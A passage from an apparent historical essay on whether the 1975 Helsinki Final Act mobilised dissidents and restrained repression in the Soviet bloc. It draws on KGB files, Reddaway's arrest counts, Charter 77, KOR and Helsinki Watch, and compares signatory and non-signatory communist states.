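The Moscow founders had asked people in all the signatory countries to set up similar groups. The first to respond lived in other Soviet republics. The dates and numbers below are Alexeyeva's.

| Group | Announced | Members arrested, 1977–78 |
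|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 12 May 1976 | 3 |
| Ukrainian | 9 November 1976 | 6 |
| Lithuanian | 1 December 1976 | 1 |
| Georgian | 14 January 1977 | 3 |
| Armenian | 1 April 1977 | 2 |

The National Security Archive (2006), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, dates the Lithuanian group to November. None of the four groups was a branch of the Moscow group. Their members came mostly from national movements, and the groups in Ukraine, Lithuania and Armenia were the first independent associations there to work openly. The Ukrainian Helsinki Human Rights Union's *The 40th Anniversary of the Ukrainian Public Group* lists among the Ukrainian founders the writer Mykola Rudenko, the lawyer Levko Lukianenko and Grigorenko, who also belonged to the Moscow group. Arrests soon ended the Georgian group, while the others found new members.

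These groups are good evidence that the text gave people a common basis for organizing. Ukrainian and Armenian patriots had their own aims, and contacts between Moscow activists and the national movements had grown slowly for years. But within eleven months of Orlov's announcement, activists in four republics had adopted the same clauses and method, and nearly the same name.

### Charter 77 and the two covenants

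In Czechoslovakia, opponents of the government could cite more than one text. The country had signed the two UN covenants in 1968, and they came into force there on 23 March 1976. That October the government printed them in its official collection of laws. In December a group of writers, philosophers and former Communist officials began to draft a manifesto, partly because the authorities had put rock musicians on trial.

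To keep the manifesto secret, about ten people collected signatures on cards without leaving the text behind, and the drafters dated their papers ten days late to mislead the police (National Security Archive, 2007). On 6 January 1977 police surrounded the car in which Václav Havel and two others were taking the manifesto to the Federal Assembly, the country's parliament. A German journalist had already given it to Western newspapers, and four of them carried the story the next day.

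RFE/RL's *Text of Charter 77* (1997) gives the manifesto in English. The drafters begin by noting that the covenants have been published, and conclude that citizens now have the right, and the state the duty, to abide by them. They then compare the government's conduct with the covenants, citing nine articles of the covenant on civil and political rights and two of the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. The subjects include free expression, religion, education, fair trials, strikes and the right to leave the country.

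Charter 77 mentions Helsinki only three times, first as the place where governments "confirmed" the covenants, then in a list of human-rights documents, and finally as the reason for the coming Belgrade conference, which helps to explain the "77" in the name. It quotes none of the Final Act's ten principles. Charter 77's letter to the Federal Assembly, which the National Security Archive has translated, also puts the covenants first and adds that the Final Act had "solemnly confirmed" their relevance.

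Judging by the wording alone, the covenants deserve most of the credit. Without them, the drafters would have had to rewrite nearly every accusation, whereas omitting the Final Act would have removed only three references. Three prominent Czech dissidents had issued a statement on the covenants as early as November 1975, according to *Socialism and Human Rights Charter 77 and the Prague Spring*.

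However, the Federal Assembly ratified the covenants that same month, three months after the Helsinki summit. If the summit prompted this, the Final Act deserves some credit for the binding text as well. The order of events does not establish whether it did, since the government had signed the covenants seven years earlier.

The Final Act did give the dissidents an audience abroad and a date, that of the Belgrade meeting. The first official American statement on the Charter, on 26 January 1977, cited the Final Act alongside the covenants and the Czechoslovak constitution. In February the US Central Intelligence Agency noted that the Charter could cause Moscow serious problems as the Belgrade meeting approached.

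The covenants were legally binding, but that did little to protect the manifesto's signatories at home. By April 1977 police had interrogated 251 people, and the country's top legal officials, including the head of its supreme court, had declared the manifesto slanderous and seditious. In October 1979 a court sentenced six signatories to between two and five years in prison for subversion. There was no independent judge to apply the covenants, so they worked much as the Final Act did, as published promises that citizens could quote but officials could ignore. Whether a promise is law may therefore matter less than how it reaches the public and who else has an interest in it.

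Only about 240 people signed Charter 77 at the start, and about 1,900 had signed by the revolution of 1989, in a country of some 15 million. They were a varied group. Havel was surprised when Zdeněk Mlynář, a former party official, arrived with more than a hundred signatures from former Communists. *Socialism and Human Rights Charter 77 and the Prague Spring* points out that, unlike most earlier protests, the manifesto did not explicitly mention 1968, the year of the failed reforms and the Soviet-led invasion. That probably made it easier for reform Communists and their old critics to sign together. In 1979, analysts at the US State Department called the Charter's prospects "bleak", partly because it had little support outside the intelligentsia.

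### KOR in Poland

In June 1976 Polish workers went on strike against steep rises in food prices. The authorities withdrew the increases, but police beat strikers, employers dismissed them and courts sent some to prison. A group of intellectuals formed the Workers' Defence Committee, known by its Polish initials, KOR, to give their families money, legal help and publicity.

Sources disagree about when KOR began. Historians usually give 23 September 1976, the date of its first public appeal, and Alexeyeva also puts it in September. The National Security Archive lists a "Committee for Social Defense" from the summer of 1977, but that was the same body under the broader name it took that year. The difference matters a little because KOR began as a response to what had happened to particular workers, and the later date makes it look like a product of the Helsinki movement.

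Members of KOR cited Poland's constitution and its international agreements, but they set up a committee to monitor compliance with Helsinki only three years later, at an American's suggestion. Jeri Laber of Helsinki Watch, a New York group, visited Warsaw in September 1979, and by her account Polish activists began organising the committee at once. By 1981 it was reporting on the treatment of Solidarity trade union members. The Final Act helped an existing Polish opposition speak to foreigners, but there is little sign that it helped create that opposition.

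### The link abroad

The dissidents' connection to Washington began before the Moscow group formed. After the summit, Representative Millicent Fenwick, a New Jersey Republican, visited Moscow with other members of the US Congress, met Orlov and two others, and asked what they thought of the Act. Fenwick went home and proposed a commission to monitor it. The House passed the bill by 240 votes to 95, according to JTA's *House Adopts Bill to Monitor Helsinki Agreement Compliance*, and it became law on 3 June 1976. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-304* (1976) directed the new Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, or Helsinki Commission, to monitor all signatories' compliance, especially on humanitarian matters. Twelve of its fifteen members came from Congress and three from the executive branch, according to the White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976).

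Alexeyeva's version, in which the conversation in Moscow came first, fits the dates. The National Security Archive's account, in which an appeal from the Moscow group persuaded Fenwick in June 1976, cannot be right, because the House had voted on her bill before then. Alexeyeva's version also means that the boomerang of foreign pressure started working before any monitoring group existed.

The commission published reports by Soviet monitors in English in February 1977, the month of Orlov's arrest. At Belgrade that autumn, American delegates accused the Soviet Union of breaking the humanitarian provisions, and Western governments used material from the monitoring groups. Alexeyeva calls this unprecedented and "a great victory", although the European delegations could not agree to support the American one. This is a well-documented case of a Soviet citizen's complaint reaching an international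 meeting. The last stage of the boomerang failed, because courts kept giving group members harsh sentences during and after the meeting.

Private groups had no direct access to the CSCE, so they had to work through governments. Andrei Zagorski makes this point in a 2019 essay collection, which *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process* (Pap, 2025) reviews. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador at Belgrade, wanted a citizens' group in the United States to do what the Moscow group had done, and he helped secure $400,000 from the Ford Foundation. The result was Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch. Many accounts say Helsinki Watch began in 1978, though its own early report gives February 1979.

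Snyder reconstructs the work of Helsinki Watch from its files, interviews and memoirs. Staff turned documents from Eastern monitors into reports, and added photographs so that readers would remember individual prisoners. They kept an office in Madrid throughout the second follow-up meeting, even after most journalists had left. When Jeri Laber of Helsinki Watch returned from a 25-day trip through Eastern Europe in 1981, the American ambassador arranged a lunch for her with fourteen Western and neutral ambassadors. She had the impression that many of them were thinking about the victims as individuals for the first time. In September 1982 activists from eighteen countries met in Italy and agreed to form the International Helsinki Federation. It started with eight national committees, some of which apparently had only one member.

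The connections were often weak. Censors blocked so many letters that in late 1981 one Czech dissident thought Helsinki Watch had gone dormant. Havel's brother Ivan told Laber that year that publicity was important but economic pressure might do more to influence the Czechoslovak government. Aryeh Neier, the organisation's vice chair, remembered general pessimism about ever having a significant effect in the Soviet bloc.

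Snyder argues that this network kept human rights prominent in East–West relations and eventually contributed to change in Eastern Europe. *Book review Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (Bloed, 2023) summarises a later book in which Snyder argues that activism became more effective as it gained supporters who would raise compliance in high-level diplomacy.

There is strong evidence that the network was busy and well connected, but the evidence that it was influential depends more on participants' opinions. A Helsinki Watch employee wrote that the delegations at Madrid regarded the organisation as "a force to be reckoned with", but employees tend to make such claims about their employers. In February 1990 Havel told Helsinki Watch that "perhaps without you, our revolution would not be". He knew the events as well as anyone, but his claim was tentative and he was a guest thanking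 friends.

### How much the text added

Soviet dissent was about ten years old when Orlov read the Final Act, and its main tactic, appealing to the West, was already established. Activists had gathered in Moscow's Pushkin Square every 5 December since 1965 and had published the Chronicle since 1968. Their appeals had sometimes succeeded. Alexeyeva mentions the early releases of the poet Joseph Brodsky and the writer Andrei Sinyavsky, and believes that concern for Western opinion was already restraining the authorities somewhat.

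Some of the people who later used the Act despised it at first. Pap writes that dissidents initially saw the conference as a Western capitulation to Soviet wishes on borders. This weakens Thomas's case less than it seems to, because people who thought badly of a document and then risked prison to monitor compliance with it must have found something in it that they could not easily get elsewhere. For Orlov, that was a promise by 34 governments to meet again.

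A harder objection is that people can cite a text without gaining any power from it. Dissidents quoted whatever their governments had signed, and Charter 77 could make almost its whole case from other documents. Thomas would answer that the Act gave scattered groups a common platform. This describes the Soviet groups very well, Charter 77 only partly, and the beginnings of KOR hardly at all. Snyder's answer fits the Czechoslovak and Polish cases better because it depends less on the Act's wording and more on the foreigners who had a reason to listen because of the Act.

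Alexeyeva's account, written in exile after the arrests, supports the mobilisation claim but not the restraint claim. She judged that the Helsinki groups had not made the government less repressive, and that this "miscalculation" had led to years in a camp for Orlov. But religious, national and human-rights movements, she wrote, had formed "a kind of coalition" in the name of Helsinki, which nobody had expected. As a founder of the group, she had no obvious motive to invent its failure, which makes the rest of her judgement easier to believe.

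The evidence supports the mobilisation claim, though unevenly. The text helped dissidents to organise in the Soviet Union from 1976 until about 1980, by which time the police had arrested most of the organisers. It helped them to be heard in more countries and for longer. In September 1982, when the last free members of the Moscow group gave up, their allies agreed to form an international federation to keep publicising the dissidents' cases.

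## Evidence from Soviet-bloc party and secret-police files

Members of the Moscow group could only guess why the KGB waited nine months before arresting Orlov. KGB chairman Yuri Andropov gave the party leadership some of the reasons in top-secret reports, and President Boris Yeltsin's government declassified a number of these in the early 1990s. Most of the files on dissidents are still closed, according to the National Security Archive.

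The reports are the best available test of the restraint claim because they show what officials feared and how they justified a decision, but they cannot show what the KGB would have done without the Final Act. Andropov also had an interest in how the leadership saw dissent. In the last months of 1975 he argued both that the threat was serious, which justified the KGB's powers, and that it had faded, which reflected well on the KGB.

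### Dissent under control, 1975

On 18 March 1975 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev spoke to the leaders of allied communist states about the coming conference. The National Security Archive, which published the speech, concludes that Brezhnev was deeply committed to the CSCE but did not fully appreciate how its humanitarian provisions might help protest movements. He believed he had an understanding with Washington that the Act meant fixed borders and non-interference. This would explain why he signed a promise he did not intend to keep at home.

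Three months after the summit, Andropov (1975), in *Some Results of the Preventative-Prophylactic Work of the State Security Organs*, told the Central Committee that crimes against the state were declining. He credited much of this to "prophylactic" work, in which officers typically summoned a person and warned them to stop. Between 1967 and 1974 the KGB used it on about 25 people for each one who was criminally punished.

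| | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 | 1971–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal punishments in KGB cases | 5,413 | 3,251 | 2,456 | 2,423 |
| Of these, for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda | 1,601 | 502 | 381 | 348 |
| Prophylactic cases | no central count | no central count | 58,298 | 63,108 |

These figures weaken the case that Helsinki made policing milder. Punishments for anti-Soviet agitation, a standard charge against critics, fell by more than two-thirds in the early 1960s, long before the conference opened. A low figure after 1975 could be a continuation of that trend.

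Criminal punishments for offences other than smuggling and currency dealing did fall faster in 1975 than the earlier trend, however. In the KGB's *Report on the Work of the Committee for State Security in 1975* (1976), Andropov counted 486 criminal punishments, 247 of them for smuggling and currency offences, which leaves 239 for everything else. The same subtraction gives a yearly average of 387 for 1971–74 and 473 for 1967–70. The drop in 1975 was about 38 per cent, compared with 18 per cent between the two earlier periods. But seven months of 1975 had passed before anyone signed the Act. Prophylactic cases also rose to about 20,000, from a yearly average of under 16,000. Some people who would once have gone to prison probably got a warning instead, which made a real difference to them, but the KGB was watching more people than before.

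In his report of 30 March 1976, Andropov also assured Brezhnev that the KGB had foiled attempts to unite anti-Soviet elements "under the banner of defense of 'human rights'" and had compromised the enemy's efforts to abuse the Final Act. Orlov announced the Moscow group six weeks later.

### What worried Andropov in December

Andropov, the KGB chairman, was much less calm in his report of 29 December 1975 (KGB, 1975). The French and Italian Communist parties had begun to criticise the Soviet treatment of dissidents, and Western radio stations were broadcasting their criticism to Soviet listeners. Andropov argued that the foreign comrades were helping the enemy to create "a legal opposition" in the Soviet Union, and that ending the prosecution of dissidents, as they wanted, would lead only to further demands.

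Andropov, the head of the KGB, wrote the report five months after the summit. It discusses foreign criticism of political arrests at length but does not mention the Final Act. He complained instead that Western propagandists were using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to make Soviet law look outdated. He did admit to some restraint, writing that when the KGB took "especially acute actions", it considered as far as possible the interests of its friends in Western countries, meaning Communist parties that had to win votes.

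Andropov defended the KGB's record with a comparison that made it look better than it was. Courts had sentenced 1,583 people under the two main articles against dissent since 1967, and 3,448 for anti-Soviet agitation in the nine years before that. But 1,416 of the earlier sentences came from 1958 alone. If that year is excluded, the average still fell between the two periods, from about 254 sentences a year to 176, but the decline is much smaller.

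Alarm could also grow as a report passed from one official to another. Andropov wrote in his report that hundreds of thousands of people had once belonged to hostile groups, such as wartime collaborators, and that many of them now worked honestly. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who later advised Gorbachev, read the report within days. In *Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev*, he summarised Andropov as believing that hundreds of thousands of people were working against the regime or would do so in the right circumstances. Andropov had been vaguer than that, which may have suited him.

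### The decision to arrest Orlov

By November 1976 the Final Act was central to the KGB's reports. In *About the Hostile Actions of the So-called Group for Assistance of Implementation* (1976), Andropov told the Central Committee that Orlov's group wanted to pressure the Soviet government, chiefly over the third basket, by casting doubt on the sincerity of its efforts to carry out the Act. He described the group's methods accurately, including its plan for international commissions. He also reported that Orlov had asked an American diplomat for official recognition and that Orlov wanted the US government to use the group's material at Belgrade.

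Andropov presented the group as the latest in a series. Dissidents had formed an "initiative group" in 1969, a human-rights committee in 1970 and a Soviet section of Amnesty International in 1973, and he claimed that the KGB had broken up or contained all three. A sceptic could conclude that Orlov would have founded some group in 1976 even without Helsinki. But on Andropov's own account, this group was new in addressing governments that had an interest in the matter and would soon meet.

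On 5 January 1977, after searches of eight homes in Moscow and Ukraine, Andropov reported that the Helsinki groups "inflict serious political damage on the Soviet State" (KGB, *Stopping Helsinki Groups*, 1977). Two weeks later, he and the Procurator-General, Roman Rudenko, proposed how to deal with four of the groups' members, including the Ukrainian writer Mykola Rudenko (no relation to the prosecutor).

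Andropov and Rudenko (1977), in *How to halt Helsinki Groups*, chose a different treatment for each:

- They wanted to charge Orlov under Article 190, on slandering the Soviet system, and to leave him free during the investigation unless he forced their hand.
- They wanted to arrest Ginzburg under Article 70, the heavier charge of anti-Soviet agitation, and to do it in the Kaluga region, where he was registered, and not in Moscow.
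- Mykola Rudenko lived in Kiev. They proposed to arrest him there but run the investigation in Donetsk.
- Tomas Venclova, of the Lithuanian group, had asked to visit the United States. They recommended letting him go, with his future to depend on how he behaved there.

Andropov and Rudenko expected trouble and argued their case carefully. They wrote that the dissidents were counting on Western protests and on a bad reaction from some Communist parties, and they did not dismiss either. They explained that warnings had failed because the dissidents now felt sure nobody would punish them. They concluded, "We have no other choice," because Orlov and the others were setting a dangerous example. They also hoped the arrests would have an effect in Poland and in Czechoslovakia, where Charter 77 had appeared two weeks before.

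These files give the restraint claim some support. These men thought that repression did them harm abroad, and they tried to limit that harm. But they decided to accept it because the monitoring groups were succeeding. In terms of the earlier worked example, the groups had raised p, the chance of exposure, and the KGB responded by arresting the people who did the exposing.

The KGB arrested Orlov in February despite the plan to leave him at liberty. He was not tried until 1978, after the Belgrade meeting had closed and Andropov had sent the leadership a further recommendation on 1 April. The delay may have spared Soviet diplomats some embarrassment at Belgrade, but Orlov was still convicted under Article 70, instead of on the lighter charge the KGB had first proposed, and received the maximum sentence.

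### How many people the KGB arrested

According to the National Security Archive, arrests of human-rights activists were unusually few in 1975 and 1976, rose sharply in 1979 after a 1977 decision to crack down, and peaked in 1983. The Archive attributes the early caution to concern for détente and for the West European Communist parties, and the crackdown to growing fear of the movement at a time when détente was bringing fewer benefits.

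The best yearly figures on political arrests come from outside the archives. Reddaway (1984), in *Soviet Policies on Dissent and Emigration*, counted 3,650 from dissident bulletins and other sources. The count includes religious believers, members of national movements and would-be emigrants as well as human-rights activists. The figures here are rounded, so the halves do not always add up to the total.

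| Year | January–June | July–December | Total | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 107 | 75 | 182 | CSCE opens in July |
| 1974 | 66 | 55 | 122 | |
| 1975 | 55 | 26 | 81 | Final Act, August |
| 1976 | 38 | 56 | 93 | Moscow group forms, May |
| 1977 | 37 | 44 | 81 | Belgrade meeting opens, October |
| 1978 | 43 | 51 | 94 | |
| 1979 | 71 | 75 | 145 | Invasion of Afghanistan, December |
| 1980 | 141 | 117 | 258 | Madrid meeting opens, November |
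| 1981 | 118 | 87 | 205 | |
| 1982 | 134 | 107 | 241 | |
| 1983 | 85 | 82 | 166 | Madrid meeting closes, September |

Nobody knows what share of all political arrests these represent. Reports from the years after 1979 were still reaching the West when Reddaway wrote, so he expected those totals to rise, and his data cannot rule out a peak in 1983. The low numbers of the mid-1970s are more reliable, because dissidents were then reporting arrests more thoroughly than ever, which should have pushed the count up.

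The table supports a Helsinki effect in two ways. Arrests halved while diplomats were drafting the Act, and they were lowest in the half-year when the leaders signed it. Reddaway thinks that Western insistence on human-rights provisions did much to restrain the police during the negotiations, and that the prospect of the Belgrade meeting then restrained them further. He also gives other reasons for the first fall in arrests, including a threat by the American National Academy of Sciences to end scientific exchanges if the Soviet authorities arrested Sakharov.

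The crackdown of 1977 barely appears in the totals because its targets were few and famous. According to a leaked summary of a briefing for Soviet editors, the leadership had decided to imprison the fifty most active dissidents and "not pay attention to the West". Reddaway believes that it soon retreated because President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, had a strong human-rights policy, and the Soviet Union still wanted concessions from the United States. These included the SALT II arms treaty, ordinary tariffs and cheap trade credits. An American law, the Jackson–Vanik amendment, tied the tariffs and credits to freedom of emigration. The number of Jews allowed to leave rose to 51,320 in 1979, and that April the Soviet government released ten political prisoners early after talks with the Americans.

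Religious believers account for more than half of the overall decline in arrests. Reddaway's tables show arrests of believers falling from 74 in 1973 to about 10 in 1975. Arrests for what he calls socio-political dissent, which includes most Moscow human-rights activists, rose from about 30 in 1975 to 43 in 1976, and half of the 1976 arrests came in the last four months of the year. The people who benefited most from the lull were mainly Baptists, few of whom had any connection with monitoring the Act.

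The restraint claim is hardest to reconcile with the years after 1979. The Final Act was unchanged, and from November 1980 delegations met in Madrid for almost three years to review it, while Helsinki Watch supplied them with cases. Yet by Reddaway's figures, known arrests rose from an average of 87 a year in 1975–78 to about 235 a year in 1980–82. Jewish emigration fell to 1,315 by 1983. Reddaway dates the start of the crackdown to November 1979, a month before the invasion of Afghanistan, and connects it with a domestic law-and-order campaign and Brezhnev's failing health. After the invasion, Western governments imposed embargoes and boycotts and the arms treaty stalled, which left the Soviet authorities with little to lose by arresting people.

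The leadership held the police back, at least in the number of arrests, when trade and arms control were at stake, but not when there was only a signed text and a review meeting. Officials sometimes admitted this. A KGB colonel told a group of Pentecostal Christians in 1980 not to compare themselves with the Jews, who "fetch a good price". Another official said that year, "We signed the Helsinki accords, but morally we are against them."

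Reddaway had no access to Soviet archives in 1984 and called parts of his account informed speculation. The January 1977 proposal, which became public later, confirms one important point in his account, that the men who ordered the arrests weighed the Western reaction.

### Explaining the arrests abroad

The leadership also put much effort into explaining itself. The Bukovsky Archive's *CPSU and SUPPRESSION OF DISSENT* indexes party and KGB papers that the former prisoner Vladimir Bukovsky copied in Moscow. In 1977 the Politburo approved a 23-page file with a letter to the French Communist Party and a 21-page file instructing ambassadors on human rights. In 1978 the party Secretariat prepared a reply to Belgian Communists on why Orlov had to stand trial, and another to Norway's Labour Party, which had asked for his release. That September the KGB reported on a "provocative" proposal to give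 Orlov and others the Nobel Peace Prize. Notes that the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin brought to Britain in 1992 describe the agency's efforts in Norway to prevent the award.

Governments do not usually take such trouble over a promise they consider meaningless, which counts against the cheap-talk theory. But the officials were trying to excuse a breach rather than avoid one, and they had a poor idea of how well their excuses worked. In the Politburo's *US special services in anti-Soviet campaign* (1977), members read that the American media were full of public concern about Carter's support for dissidents and offered no serious arguments for that support. Most American newspaper readers would have found this description inaccurate.

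Expulsion was another way to limit the diplomatic damage from repression. Andropov wrote in December 1975 that stripping critics of their citizenship and sending them abroad had "proven to be effective", and the Politburo did this to Grigorenko in 1978. Exiles could still give interviews, but they were no longer prisoners whose cases foreign ministers could raise.

### East Germany's applicants

In East Germany the Act had its largest following among people who wanted to leave, most of whom did not think of themselves as dissidents. The party newspaper printed the text in August 1975. In the Act's third basket, the signatories promised to deal with requests to join relatives "in a positive and humanitarian spirit". People without relatives in the West could turn to Principle VII, which refers to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the Declaration includes a right to leave any country.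 Applicants quoted these passages to local officials. In 1976 Karl-Heinz Nitschke, a doctor in the Saxon town of Riesa, organised a petition for the right to leave and collected dozens of signatures. The Stasi, the East German secret police, arrested him, and West Germany bought his release the following year.

East Germans filed fewer than 10,000 new applications to emigrate each year in the late 1970s and more than 50,000 in 1984. In September 1983, within days of the close of the Madrid meeting, the government published its first rules on applying for family reunification. In 1984 it let tens of thousands of people leave, apparently hoping to end the problem, but many more people concluded that applying worked.

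West German money is the obvious rival explanation for the 1984 departures. West Germany had been buying the freedom of East German prisoners since 1963, twelve years before Helsinki, and eventually paid for more than 30,000 of them. In the summer of 1983 it guaranteed a billion-mark bank loan to East Germany, and a second large loan followed in 1984. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the Madrid meeting or the loans led to the departures.

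Linkage and mobilisation are easier to tell apart by whose behaviour each explains. Money gave the East German state a reason to let people out, but it gave ordinary citizens no grounds for asking to leave. The Act gave them those grounds and some protection when they applied in writing, although applicants still risked losing their jobs and sometimes went to prison. The growth in applications is therefore fairly good evidence for the mobilisation claim, while the departures are better evidence for linkage.

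The Stasi adapted as the KGB had. A directive of January 1976 set out methods of *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", in which officers spread rumours about a target, wrecked the target's career or turned friends against one another. These methods involved no trial that foreigners could observe. A fall in political trials in East Germany may therefore reflect the change in methods more than any greater tolerance of dissent.

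### Gorbachev and the Vienna meeting

Gorbachev inherited the harsh policy, and for more than a year the KGB went on much as before. The KGB (1986) reported to him that it had charged 535 people in 1985 and given prophylactic treatment to 15,274 more. The number charged is close to the 486 punishments of 1975, in the supposedly mild period. Both figures include nonpolitical cases, so they are a poor guide to how freely people could speak.

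The third follow-up meeting opened in Vienna in November 1986. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, surprised the other delegations by proposing a human-rights conference in Moscow. Western governments could now ask for something in return for attending, and over the next two years they pressed for the release of prisoners, freer emigration and an end to the jamming of foreign radio.

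On 26 December 1986 the KGB's chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, proposed pardoning dissidents who agreed to stop their activities, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *TERROR & REPRESSION IN USSR, post-1974*. Marchenko, one of the founders of the Moscow group, had died in prison earlier that month. By 15 January the KGB (1987) counted 288 people serving sentences under the main articles against dissent, 55 of them in exile. Western organisations listed about 700 prisoners of conscience, including people in psychiatric hospitals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev’s Record Is Spotty*.

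Chebrikov's condition suggests that the KGB had not come to believe in Principle VII. It still regarded dissent as an offence that a person could promise not to repeat. The decision to empty the camps came from the party leadership, which had its own reasons. Gorbachev wanted arms agreements and better relations with the West, and he needed the support of educated people for reform at home. At the Vienna meeting he could exchange prisoner releases for recognition and gain a commitment that reformers could quote against officials who resisted. But because he had already decided to repress less, he had less to fear from signing stronger terms, so the Vienna commitments may have been more a result of the change than a cause of it.

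The concluding document of January 1989 had much stronger terms than the 1975 Final Act. In it, the governments promised to respect everyone's right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to it. They also promised to respect citizens' right to monitor, alone or with others, how the CSCE commitments were being carried out, the activity for which Orlov had served nine years in camps and exile.

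In January 1989, the East German leader Erich Honecker pleaded against a clause that would make Helsinki groups legal. He had no plans for reform that the clause could help, and more than 100,000 applications to leave the country were pending. After more than thirteen years' experience of the Final Act, he did not treat another nonbinding text as harmless. But Moscow accepted the clause, and Honecker's government joined the consensus.

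## Evidence from comparisons between countries, causes and periods

Honecker lost power in October 1989, nine months after his government accepted the Vienna document. By the end of that year communist leaders had also fallen or given way in Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. All six countries had signed the Final Act, which fits the collapse claim. But in some of them hardly anyone had used the Act, and one-party rule soon ended in two communist countries that had never signed it.

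### Signatories and non-signatories

The conference was for Europe and North America, so Mongolia and China had no seat at it. Albania could have come but refused.

| Country | Signed in 1975 | Organised opposition before the crisis | Debt to the West | How one-party rule ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Yes | Millions of Solidarity members | Heavy | Talks, then elections in June 1989 |
| Hungary | Yes | Small, but growing fast by 1988 | Heavy | Talks, then elections in 1990 |
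| Czechoslovakia | Yes | Tiny but well known | Light | Collapse after mass protests, November 1989 |
| Romania | Yes | Isolated individuals | Almost all repaid | Violent revolt, December 1989 |
| Bulgaria | Yes | A few new groups | Substantial | Party removed its leader, then won the 1990 election |
| Albania | No | None | Almost none | Student protests, December 1990 |
| Mongolia | No | None | Almost none | Protests from December 1989; party leaders resigned in March 1990 |
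| China | No | Student groups formed during the protests | Small for its size | It did not; the army crushed the protests in June 1989 |

Czechoslovakia is the most favourable case for the Act. The political scientists Linz and Stepan, in *Varieties of Post-Totalitarian Regimes*, call its government "frozen" because after 1968 it tried no market reforms and had driven its reformers out of the party. Yet Charter 77 and a related group survived for more than a decade, despite regular jailings. Linz and Stepan think Helsinki gave them the opportunity, though they overstate the Act when they write that the government accepted international monitoring of human rights. The groups remained very small. In a party paper that dissidents obtained in the summer of 1989, the secret police estimated the hard core of the opposition at about sixty people, with some five hundred supporters.

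The Act had almost no effect in Romania. The writer Paul Goma launched a human-rights movement there in 1977, but Petrescu and Petrescu (2005), in *Resistance and Dissent under Communism*, find that no critical intellectual after him organised a protest of more than about two dozen people. The larger protests came from workers with economic grievances. Coal miners in the Jiu Valley struck in 1977 over pensions and working hours, and truck workers in Brașov rioted in 1987 after a pay cut, when food and heating were scarce. The Helsinki Commission (1988) reported that an amnesty in January 1988 had freed most prisoners of conscience, but that the security police were cutting dissidents' telephone lines and intercepting their post.

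Foreign governments also had little left to withhold from Romania. In 1988 its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, gave up the country's trade privileges in the United States, which depended on a yearly review of its human-rights record, and by the spring of 1989 he had repaid nearly all its foreign debt. Neither monitoring nor linkage could put much pressure on the government, yet it fell within days of the first protests in Timișoara.

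Bulgaria had even less of a Helsinki movement. The Helsinki Commission later described Bulgaria's 1988 human-rights record as among the worst of any signatory. On 1 November 1989, twelve people founded a committee to monitor the Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bulgarian Group to Monitor Rights*. Party colleagues removed Todor Zhivkov, who had led the country for 35 years, only nine days later, so the committee can't plausibly be credited with his removal.

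Albania had not signed the Final Act and had no Soviet protection. It had broken with Moscow in the early 1960s, and its 1976 constitution banned foreign loans. Mongolia was a Soviet satellite with Soviet troops stationed there. Its first big democracy demonstration took place on 10 December 1989, the anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so people far outside the CSCE had another human-rights text to cite.

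These cases suggest that neither the Act nor an organised opposition decided when communist rule ended. Petrescu and Petrescu also conclude that the strength of civil society did not decide the timing, but they think it affected how quickly countries became democratic afterwards. The first competitive elections fit this fairly well. The communists lost in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. They won in Bulgaria, Albania and Mongolia, and a party led by former communists won in Romania. East Germany is an exception, since its communists lost even though the opposition was weak. However, its voters could choose sister parties of the West German parties.

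If the Act helped dissidents survive as recognisable leaders, it may have shaped 1989 mainly by influencing who governed next. Even this is uncertain, because the countries with stronger oppositions had other advantages. Czechoslovakia had been a democracy between the world wars, and Hungary had been loosening party control since 1962, when its leader announced that "those who are not against us, are with us".

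### What so few cases can prove

A wider count gives the Act much more support. Fifteen states had long-established communist governments in the 1980s, excluding Afghanistan, Cambodia and several Marxist governments in Africa and Arabia. All eight that had signed the Act lost one-party rule by the end of 1991. Of the seven that had not signed, Albania and Mongolia lost it, while China, Cuba, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam kept it. If the ten states that lost one-party rule had been picked at random, they would have included all eight signatories only about once in 143 draws.

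But sorting the same fifteen countries by whether the Soviet army had protected their governments gives exactly the same result.

| | Lost one-party rule by the end of 1991 | Kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the Final Act | 8 | 0 |
| Did not sign | 2 | 5 |
| Soviet Union, its six Warsaw Pact allies and Mongolia | 8 | 0 |
| Other communist states | 2 | 5 |

Sorting the countries by whether they signed the Act gives the same groups as sorting them by whether they depended on Moscow, except for Yugoslavia, which signed but did not depend on Moscow, and Mongolia, which depended on Moscow but did not sign. One-party rule ended in both, so we cannot use them to determine which explanation is right.

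The countries also influenced one another, which makes the odds of one in 143 meaningless as a test. If the Act helped the Polish opposition, and events in Poland then encouraged people in Ulaanbaatar, the Act influenced Mongolia even though Mongolia hadn't signed it. For the same reason, the cases of Mongolia and Albania cannot prove that communism would have fallen without Helsinki. Their communist governments gave way after those in Poland, Hungary and East Germany, when a communist government anywhere near Europe looked much weaker than it had a year earlier.

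China differs from the European cases in too many respects to serve as a control. It had not signed the Final Act, but its leaders also had their own army, a fast-growing economy and no foreign patron who might abandon them. Signing also did not guarantee restraint. Romania had signed, yet Ceaușescu's forces fired on crowds in December 1989, six months after the Chinese army did, and he fell because the army changed sides.

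The cases can refute only the strongest generalisations. They show that a communist government could fall even if it had not signed the Act or faced no organised opposition. They leave open whether the Act influenced events in Poland and Moscow, on which the rest of the bloc depended.

### Rival causes

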